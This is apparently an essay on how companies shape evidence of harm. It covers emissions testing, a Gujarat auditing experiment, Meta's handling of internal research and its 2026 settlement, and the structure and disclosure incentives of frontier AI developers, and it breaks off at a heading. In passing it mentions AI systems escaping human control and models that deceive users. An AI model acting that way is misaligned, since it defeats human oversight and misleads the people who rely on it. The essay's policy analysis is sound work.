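Many American states require regular emissions tests after a car is sold, and most leave the testing to private garages. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could attract customers by being lenient but not by charging less. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Regular customers also bring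 in repair work, which is worth far more than the test.

Stations with more rivals nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each additional station within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age, mileage and location. About 7% of cars failed, so an additional station would lead to roughly one in 80 failing cars passing instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

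Evidence from Bennett and colleagues suggests that competition itself raised pass rates, rather than some innocent feature of busy areas, such as better mechanics. They found no increase with competition at stations that tested only their owner's fleet, such as a city's own vehicles, and had no customers to lose. The increase was also confined to cars built before 2001, whose results were easier to manipulate because the rules allowed more incomplete readings. New stations, which urgently needed customers, responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Competition had no clear effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to shop around.

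Together these comparisons are strong evidence that competition caused some of the leniency, though the study was not an experiment. The effect is small compared with the total amount of cheating. Earlier studies, mostly of an older type of test, estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. A station with no rival within two blocks still has an incentive to attract repair work, and its customers can drive further. Most of the cheating would therefore probably continue if there were fewer stations, because drivers would still choose their own inspectors.

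### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat had the same weakness in its factory audits. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. As safeguards, an auditor could work for a plant for only three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while taking the required samples cost around $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

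Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They took all 473 eligible plants around two large cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly chose 233 of them for a new system that ran for two years. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

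1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

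Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates (fine dust and droplets), but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors had placed 73% of plants just below the limit, presumably because such a reading would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously low.

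| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings actually there, on repeat measurement | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants they audited under the new one. The fall was therefore not simply the result of better auditors moving to the new system.

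Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. The margin of error is wide, from almost no change to a fall of about 0.4. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations.

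The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity less than 10% of the time when a plant was slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of the time when a plant was more than ten times over. Honest reports were therefore dangerous mainly for the worst polluters, and those were the plants that cleaned up.

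Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. Each year about 30% of the plants in the new system submitted no audit, so the reform did not reach every polluter.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't establish which parts mattered, though there is some weaker evidence about two of them. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Auditors whose work had recently been checked also reported more accurately at plants in the old system, perhaps because they thought they might be checked there too.

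Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work well alone. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and skip the samples, or accept a bribe. Without random assignment, an auditor who passed the checks would still gain customers by being known as lenient. The central fund may be the easiest part to adopt, but a government that copied only the fund would have little evidence that it works by itself.

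The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers who did the checks could eventually start colluding with the auditors. Random assignment works better for a factory that an auditor can inspect in a day than for a company whose accounts take months to learn. For such companies, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years. Longer assignments might also suit outside assessors of AI models, whose terms the developers currently set.

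### Competition among producers and among inspectors

Competition between inspectors encouraged leniency in New York, and auditors in Gujarat were more honest once they no longer had to compete for clients. The effect of competition between producers is less clear. The German carmakers did more damage by cooperating, but Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found more cheating where carmakers faced stronger competition. The researchers compared emissions on the road with each company's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers.

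These findings are compatible if competition mainly gives customers more of what they want. Car buyers want boot space and a low price, and few would pay extra to spare strangers from NOx. Competing carmakers are therefore tempted to save money on pollution control, and an agreement among them makes doing so safer. Similarly, drivers who take old cars for testing want a pass, and factory owners want a clean audit report.

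When some buyers care about a product's effect on others, competition should push companies to disclose it, as Grossman's model predicts. Carmakers seem to have anticipated this. Ten of them, including BMW and Volkswagen, admitted to the CMA, the British competition regulator, that they had agreed not to compete in advertising how much of their cars could be recycled (*Car industry settles competition law case*). In April 2025 the European Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association about €458 million over a recycling cartel, according to the law firm Bird & Bird.

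Regulators therefore have good reason to protect competition between producers, who can expose each other as Daimler did, and to stop inspectors from competing to please the companies they inspect. Having only a few large inspectors is not a reliable substitute for stopping this. Duflo and colleagues think large auditors have more reputation to lose, but they note that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have produced unreliable reports without supervision. In every existing market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor.

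## Social media: companies that study their own users

Facebook and Instagram collect data on their effects as they operate, because they record what people watch, post and report. The textile plants in Gujarat, by contrast, had to pay somebody to measure their pollution. Meta, which owns both platforms, therefore holds much of the evidence of any harm before anyone asks for it, and decides which employees and outside scientists can see it.

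Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, compare social media companies' control of data about their users to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. Exxon never had that advantage, since anyone could measure the temperature. DuPont had a similar advantage with PFOA, but it could stay ignorant by refusing to pay for a study. It is harder for a social media company to stay ignorant, because the staff who remove harmful posts see what kinds there are and how common they are.

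### How a platform can shape the evidence

Most of the methods that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe involve no fraud. Company scientists sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, so the company can release flattering results and withhold the rest. Meta's researchers have published evidence that Facebook helps people recover from grief, encourages them to vote and is linked to longer life. These findings may be true, but they cover only some of the platform's effects.

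Selective publication is even harder to spot in research on remedies. When hate speech surged during protests in 2020, Facebook banned several key accounts, and its employees later reported that hate speech had fallen substantially. But hate speech rose and fell on every platform in that period, so a measure with no effect could also have seemed to work if it was introduced at the peak. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on a measure that failed, although the company has had a problem with hate speech since it began.

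A company can also change the product while scientists are measuring it. Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on experiments about the platforms' political effects, and registered their plans in advance. During the study Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, so the scientists were measuring a less harmful product than usual. The measures became public only after the first results had appeared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters to a factory only while its pollution is being measured, which is roughly what Volkswagen's software did. Meta's motive may have been different from Volkswagen's, since it had an obvious reason to suppress inflammatory posts around an election.

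### Two standards of proof

One of the 2020 experiments examined how people voted after they stopped using the platform. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015, meaning that if leaving the platform had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance only 1.5% of the time.

The researchers then corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Such corrections are sensible because, as in the heart trials, a study that tests many outcomes will often produce a false alarm. The corrected figure was 0.076, above the cut-off of 0.05, so the researchers reported the effect as not significant.

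Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers had used looser standards when they were looking for benefits:

| Study | Standard | Would the 2.6% effect count? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to well-being (2010) | p below 0.1 | Yes |
| Benefits to voter turnout (2012) | p below 0.05 | Yes |
| Possible harm in the 2020 election | below 0.05 after correction | No |

The effect would meet the 2010 standard even after the correction. Before the correction, the data were consistent with a fall of about 0.5% to 4.7%. "Not significant" therefore means the evidence was too weak to rule out chance, but a legislator could easily read it as proof that the platform had no effect.

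The comparison does not show that Meta chose a strict standard to hide harm. Social scientists became much more careful about multiple tests between 2010 and the 2020s, and the later team included outside academics. But whatever the reason for the difference in standards, anyone who counts significant findings for and against the platforms will get a biased total.

### What insiders and lawsuits disclosed

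In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal documents that included research on how Instagram affected teenagers' mental health. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said critics had used the documents to create a "false narrative".

Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, after he and five other current and former employees had supplied Congress with evidence. According to *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025), researchers on sensitive subjects had to get lawyers' approval for their plans, data and reports. He said Meta restricted the questions they could ask, softened or erased findings, and destroyed recordings and notes. He also said Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

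One of Sattizahn's surveys found that 44% of people using Meta's virtual reality headsets had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks. That figure includes rudeness, which 39% reported, and physical sexual advances, which 14% reported. Sattizahn said Meta then removed the questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. Meta says any deletions protected the privacy of minors. That could explain why it erased a recording of a child, but not why it dropped a question from future surveys.

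In a November 2025 court filing, lawyers for American school districts described "Project Mercury", a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen tested the effects of deactivating Facebook (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025). People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta did not publish the results and called off further work. One employee worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad".

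The plaintiffs say Meta nonetheless told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. That answer may have been literally true, because the quoted results concern people in general who left Facebook, not girls on Instagram. But Meta could evidently measure some harms. Sattizahn's research on Marketplace, Facebook's buying and selling service, found that 9% of users, or about 90 million people, had a bad experience in a month.

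Meta says it stopped Project Mercury because the method was flawed. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the study a pilot that had failed to overcome "expectation effects", according to Legal Reader. He meant that people who believe social media is bad for them may report feeling better after quitting only because they expected to.

### The dispute over how much harm there is

Stone's objection is serious because people who stop using Facebook know they have stopped, so the study could not have a placebo group as a drug trial can. Even so, a staff researcher quoted in the filing insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. If the pilot's method was inadequate, that was a reason to design a better study.

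Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that experiments like this can also understate harm. Most participants have used the platforms for years, and a few weeks away may not undo depression or extremism that built up slowly. Their friends are still online, so participants are still exposed indirectly, like non-smokers in an office full of smokers. A short break could make the platforms look either more or less harmful than they are.

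Researchers can instead compare heavy and light users without an experiment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that such studies consistently find harm, and complain that prominent reviews dismiss them. But teenagers may spend more time online because they are already unhappy. MLex (2026) reported that, at a trial in August 2026, Meta challenged the methods of Jean Twenge, a psychologist and paid expert witness who links heavy use to poor mental health.

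Meta's own research has the same ambiguity. It found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The feed may have caused the problems or responded to interests the teenagers already had. Scientists could begin to distinguish these explanations by tracking what each teenager saw and when. Meta is sharing data on teenagers with four outside laboratories, but the terms forbid them from requesting the specific content users saw. So some of the uncertainty Meta relies on in court comes from its own control of the data.

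### Did leaks discourage research?

Polinsky and Shavell warn that a duty to disclose test results discourages companies from testing. The risk of a leak should have much the same effect. Suppose a survey would lead to product improvements worth $1 million but has a 50% chance of finding serious harm, and publicity about the harm would cost the company $100 million. The survey is then worth running only if the chance that a harmful finding leaks is below 2%. After Haugen's leak, managers at Meta presumably thought the chance was higher.

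A company worried that its research will leak can drop a survey or make leaks less likely. Sattizahn says Meta did both. According to him, it responded to Haugen's disclosures by locking down internal discussion groups and telling researchers to write reports in ways that limited the company's risk. But he was still running surveys on harm in 2022. The leaks seem to have affected which questions researchers could ask and who saw the answers more than whether Meta did any research.

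Evidence from the trials supports part of his account. Lawyers for the states showed a jury a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting teen-safety information before it reached Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, according to MLex (2026). If they were right, secrecy kept information from the person best placed to act on it. Mosseri denied a cover-up, testifying that he was not encouraging his team "to hide anything" (KTVU, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, 2026).

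Leaks are probably only part of the explanation. Project Mercury dates from 2020, the year before Haugen's disclosures, so Meta may have been willing to abandon awkward research even before the leaks. Much of the evidence comes from former employees who are critical of the company. Nobody can say how much research the leaks prevented without a count of Meta's safety studies before and after 2021.

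Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that forcing companies to publish internal research could discourage them from doing it. As a weaker alternative, they suggest making companies disclose which experiments they run, even if the results stay private. Public registers already do this for drug trials. A register would have revealed that Project Mercury existed, though not that Meta had removed questions from a survey.

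### Outsiders lose access to the data

In the mid-2010s most platforms let researchers collect data through an API, which lets outside software query a company's systems. The platforms restricted this after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on Facebook users without their consent. Privacy was a real concern, but the platforms kept tightening the restrictions. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, and X (formerly Twitter) ended affordable access for academics. X told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

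The terms of any remaining access can bias the results. Researchers usually have to delete from their datasets any post that the platform has removed, so they undercount the most harmful material. The data also mostly cover what users do and include little about how the platform chooses what to show them, so research tends to concentrate on users' behaviour rather than the product's design.

The team that caught Volkswagen could test its cars without the company's permission. Social media researchers can come closest to this by collecting data from willing users or public pages, but those who try have faced legal threats, including one from Facebook to New York University's Ad Observatory. Independent scientists also have far less money than the companies. If Meta spent 1% of its 2024 research and development budget on studying its effects on people, that would be $438 million, compared with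 $267 million in US federal grants for misinformation research over four years.

The European Union's Digital Services Act tries to reopen access by requiring large platforms to give data to approved researchers. In October 2025 Bak-Coleman and colleagues called this an essential first step whose effectiveness was still unproven. An earlier voluntary scheme, Social Science One, suggests what could go wrong. Researchers waited almost two years for Facebook's data, and had already produced several papers when they learned that nearly half the users with identified political preferences were missing from it. Nothing indicates that Facebook did this on purpose, but the researchers had no other source to check the data against.

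A legal right of access would shorten the wait, but it would not reveal missing data. To detect gaps, a regulator would need a check like Gujarat's repeat measurements, such as comparing a sample of the platform's data with records collected from volunteers.

### The trials of 2026

On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing platforms that harm young people (Novak Jones and Raymond, 2026, *YouTube, Snap and TikTok settle school district's social media addiction claims*). The jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed.

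ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) describes a larger defeat in New Mexico. The state accused Meta of knowingly damaging children's mental health and hiding what it had learned about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps. In March a jury found thousands of violations, and the penalties totaled $375 million. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and make its platforms safer.

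Twenty-nine other states had sued Meta together in 2023, and the first four went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Jurors saw a document stating that on regulation "sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine". When lawyers questioned an executive about it, he said he did not remember whether he had written it. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, testified that he was told the team existed mainly to protect Meta in lawsuits. He said his colleagues had wanted to turn on break reminders by default for younger teenagers, but did not get approval because of the effect on how long and how often people used the product (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). Instagram's chief, Adam Mosseri, objected that the states were focusing on one feature among many. Meta has since turned the reminders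 on by default for teenagers.

The trial also covered what Meta had avoided learning. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies* that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, described a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13. When a legal duty depends on what a company knows, the company has a reason not to find out. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that in June the judge had ruled that Meta did not meet a federal privacy law's rules on parental consent, if that law applied, but left the question of what Meta knew about under-13s for trial.

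### The settlement

Meta settled on 26 August, in the second week of the trial, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It admitted no wrongdoing. Texas made a separate deal for about $1 billion, which is why some reports put the total at $18 billion. Some of the terms depend on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar ones, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) explains:

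| | Meta alone | If the three rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the states | About $12 billion | Up to about $17 billion |
| Default daily limit for under-18s | Two hours | One hour |
| Default night-time block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |

Meta has a reason to accept a deal under which it would pay more if its rivals accepted the same limits. It says teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another, so it would lose fewer users if every app had the same restrictions. DuPont similarly preferred an international limit on CFCs to an American one. The arrangement also gives the states another reason to pursue the other companies, though the judge doubted that the additional payments would ever come due, according to the Daily Journal.

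The guaranteed payments are small for a company of Meta's size. Spread evenly over ten years, they come to about $1.2 billion a year, or about two days of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Newsday (2026) reported that Meta's shares rose about 1% on the day. The limits on teenagers' use could cost the company more, because less time on the apps means less advertising.

Meta also had less time to profit from delay than earlier companies. It settled five years after Haugen's leak, whereas the tobacco companies settled 44 years after the Frank Statement. At a discount rate of 8%, a five-year delay reduces the present value of a penalty by only about a third. The delay was shorter because employees could copy files and courts could demand them, even though scientists were still arguing about the harm.

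*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes how the states will check Meta's compliance. Meta and a committee of attorneys general will agree on an independent auditor, who can see raw data and internal communications and report concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to fix it. This is stronger than the usual arrangement, where a company picks its own auditor. But the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and scientists are unlikely to see the data. The settlement also ended the trial before Zuckerberg could testify.

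The settlement left in place hundreds of claims by school districts and individuals, and more evidence may emerge from them. YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled one district's case on undisclosed terms in May, when about 1,200 districts still had cases pending.

### The same route against chatbot makers

Section 230, a US law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs suing social media companies avoided it by challenging product design instead. According to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, chatbot makers have a weaker claim to this protection because their own models generate the text, and courts have rejected the defence for chatbots.

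On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that ChatGPT is dangerous, is to blame for users' suicides and played a part in mass shootings. It also seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. No court has tested these claims yet. By the time Florida sued, OpenAI faced more than 20 lawsuits, and Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, had settled.

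Families suing over a chatbot may have better evidence than people who drank water containing PFOA, because they can sometimes find the conversations on a relative's phone. But they cannot see how many other users had similar conversations, or what the company's tests found before release. They need a court order for that, and a court can issue one only after someone has been hurt and a lawsuit has been filed.

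## Frontier AI: the four features in today's market

A family can sue a chatbot maker only after someone has used the chatbot. But some dangers that AI developers describe, such as systems that escape human control, could come from a model that no customer has used. The structure of the industry largely determines how much outsiders can learn about such a model before it causes harm.

### How many companies are at the frontier

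*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures the industry from outside, estimates the computing power that five leading developers used in December 2025. The estimates are in units of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI models.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
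| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

Together the five used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million running worldwide in the main scenario of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Smaller developers, recommendation systems and many other uses took up the rest. A newcomer could therefore find computing power, but would probably have to rent it from an established company. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's supply, up from 63% in early 2024.

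Revenue is more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so the two American companies take about 91% of the eight companies' AI revenue. The comparison leaves out Google and Meta, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from their advertising revenue.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, considers the market competitive. It cites research in which the lead passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and says that prices for a given quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. But a competitive market can still have few enough leading companies for all of them to keep quiet about harm, as about six cigarette companies did.

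Unlike the cigarette companies, though, an AI developer might have a safer product to advertise. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety. Four of the five developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but nothing public suggests that it limits its members' testing the way the tobacco companies allegedly limited theirs.

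The leading developers depend on each other commercially. Anthropic rents most of its computing power from Amazon and from Google, a direct rival. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to Google's cloud at $121.3 billion. Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year to use data centres, and it names SpaceX and Microsoft among the few customers that supply a large part of its revenue. A company has less reason to expose a rival's safety problems when that rival is also its supplier or customer.

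The market may also become more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that their share will double in two and a half years if their computing power quadruples each year while the world's total triples.

### What outsiders can test for themselves

Some developers publish the numerical parameters of their models, so anyone with enough computers can run, alter and test the models. The best of these open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In October 2026, the leading open-weight model in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI found that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

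An outside scientist can therefore check some of the industry's claims without permission, much as the West Virginia team could test a Volkswagen. If a company says its newest model can break into well-defended computers, outsiders should be able to find out within about half a year whether a model at that level can. If a company played down such a danger, outsiders would find it in other developers' models fairly soon.

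Testing one company's model is a much better guide to what rivals' models can do than to how they behave. Two models may be equally good at hacking, but only one may deceive its users, because their makers trained them differently. Testing GLM-5.3, for example, reveals little about whether Anthropic's latest model follows instructions.

### What a known harm would cost

Anthropic sells only AI, so a discovery that badly damaged trust in its models would threaten the whole company. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, so almost all the profit it could lose is future profit. When it listed on the stock market in November, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter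 revenue.

Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the current rate. Spread evenly over two decades, it comes to about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of current revenue. With costs like these, the company needs its sales to keep growing.

Anthropic could survive a temporary halt. Six months without sales would cost it about $34 billion in revenue, and it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. A lasting loss of confidence would cost far more. If news of a dangerous test result reduced the company's value by 5%, shareholders would lose $75 billion, more than four times the $17 billion that Meta may pay the states over children's safety.

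The risk is also close to the centre of the business plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Evidence that using AI to build better AI is too dangerous to continue would therefore threaten much more than one product.

Google is less exposed because it earns most of its money from advertising. Its AI laboratory, DeepMind, probably uses a little under half of the company's AI computing power. But Google has built AI into its search engine, and it expects to collect $121.3 billion from its rival Anthropic, so it would lose money if customers abandoned Anthropic's models. Judging Google's exposure by DeepMind's sales would therefore considerably understate it.

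In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI declared that the leading models were dangerous and needed regulation, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The oil and ozone cases might lead one to expect Google to be franker about danger than companies that sell only AI. How much of a company's profit depends on AI is evidently a poor guide to whether it will issue general warnings, but it may still be a good guide to whether it will publish a damaging result about a particular model.

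Anthropic also acknowledges in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public anger and strict rules for all of them. American nuclear operators reached the same conclusion about reactors after Three Mile Island, so they began inspecting one another.

### Employees who own the company

Much of what outsiders know about tobacco and social media companies came from insiders who copied documents. Employees of AI companies would risk unusually large sums by doing the same. Anthropic's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion of its shares at the listing price, an average of $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*).

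Holdings vary widely around the average. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each of the seven founders holds about 240 million shares. At $83 a share, each founder's stake is worth about $19.9 billion. If the $232 billion includes the founders' shares, everyone else averages about $17.5 million. On either average, an employee who revealed something that cut the share price by 10% would lose well over a million dollars.

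Staff other than the founders could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Until then, most of their wealth depends on the share price. After that, their wealth might make them bolder, since an engineer with $10 million in the bank doesn't need the job.

Some employees have already risked or given up large sums to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this put about $2 million of shares at risk. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions. Both were worried about AI in general as well as their employers' conduct, so their example does not prove that an employee would leak a particular test result.

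The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their personal motive to protect the share price, though each would still keep about $4 billion.

### Whether a stock market listing forces disclosure

A company that sells shares to the American public must tell investors what could go wrong. These risks take up 93 of the 335 main pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. The risks Anthropic lists include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse advanced AI or let it act with too little control.

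The duty has already brought out at least one important fact. In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", wording that Rijo notes was new. Meeting that definition triggers extra safety requirements under the company's safety policy. A regulator with no access to the company would have had trouble learning that it might be close to doing so.

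But the law protects people who buy the shares. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) objects that everyone else bears the risk without being asked. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) compares the prospectus with his register of 103 harms from AI. The prospectus mentions excessive reliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. It covers harm to outsiders only where that harm could become a cost to Anthropic.

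Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to weigh the public's interests against its shareholders'. Delaware law requires such a company to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says that Anthropic's reports describe effort more than results, and he proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement". He has an interest in this proposal because the statement would draw on his register, but his criticism of the reports is correct.

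Past cases give little reason to expect that a stock market listing alone will make companies much more open about harm. Philip Morris, DuPont, Exxon and Volkswagen were all listed when they hid or disputed evidence of harm. A long list of possible dangers in a prospectus can even protect a company, since investors who lose money will find it harder to claim they weren't warned. And a company that warns in its prospectus that a model could cause harm need not disclose whether a test last month showed that it would.

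The threat of shareholder lawsuits may be the more useful change. In Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's model of such disputes, greater liability makes managers disclose more. If Anthropic hid a serious incident and its share price later collapsed, investors would lose far more money than the victims of most industrial accidents, and they could afford good lawyers. But the threat of lawsuits protects the public only when a harm is large enough to move the share price, and it doesn't make a company run a test.

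### Who does the science

Companies build nearly all the leading models. They produced almost 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% the year before, according to Stanford University's AI Index. No university is likely to catch up. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training. By Epoch AI's estimates, that half would be equivalent to roughly 870,000 H100 chips by the end of the year.

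According to *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), companies also do a large part of the research on AI safety and have published less of it since about 2020. Hiscott cites a finding that papers written entirely by industry authors are about 73% more likely to be highly cited than papers written entirely by academics. Better computers and bigger teams could explain the difference without any bias, but a policymaker who reads the most-cited papers will still read a disproportionate amount of industry research.

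Worries about industry money in universities predate the current AI boom. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), first circulated in 2020, compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. It also examined workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, from 2015 to 2019. All but one had an organiser with current or recent ties to a large technology company. The exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

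Hiscott also reports a 2020 survey of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty had at some time received money from a large technology company or worked for one. These percentages may exaggerate the faculty's ties to industry, because a single grant or job many years ago is enough to count. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone, and they point out that historians know the tobacco companies' intentions only because of litigation. They also found that Google had itself treated funding as a reason for distrust when it dismissed a campaign group's criticism because Oracle, a competitor, funded the group.

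*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* describes a more recent example. In 2024 seventeen researchers published an article arguing that strong AI regulation should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of them had links to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose, including a vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several start-ups. The article was later updated with a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The argument could still be right, and the other twelve authors apparently had no such ties, but legislators needed to know about the links to judge a call for delay.

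Safety research tools can also mislead without anyone intending it. *Pitfalls* describes a study of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. The study found that many supposed tests of harmlessness mostly measured how capable a model was. A company that makes its model more capable can then report that the model has become safer.

Charity may become a new source of dependence. Anthropic matches shares that its staff donate, which led to $2 billion in accounting charges in the third quarter. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg describes the "enormous riches" about to reach non-profits. The founders' pledges add about $111 billion at the listing price. If 1% of that went to research on the dangers of AI, it would exceed $1.1 billion, more than three times what the tobacco companies' research council spent in 45 years, without adjusting for inflation.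 Many of the donors sincerely want that research done, but non-profits that hold or hope to receive Anthropic shares would have a financial reason to want the company to do well.

Access matters more than money for the organisations that test unreleased models. METR, a non-profit tester, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. A wealthy donor can pay METR's staff, but only the developer can give them access to an unreleased model, and the developer largely sets the terms. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small US government agency, evaluates models that some companies submit voluntarily, whereas in the 1920s the Bureau of Mines at least owned the laboratory where it tested leaded petrol.

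### Models that stay inside the company

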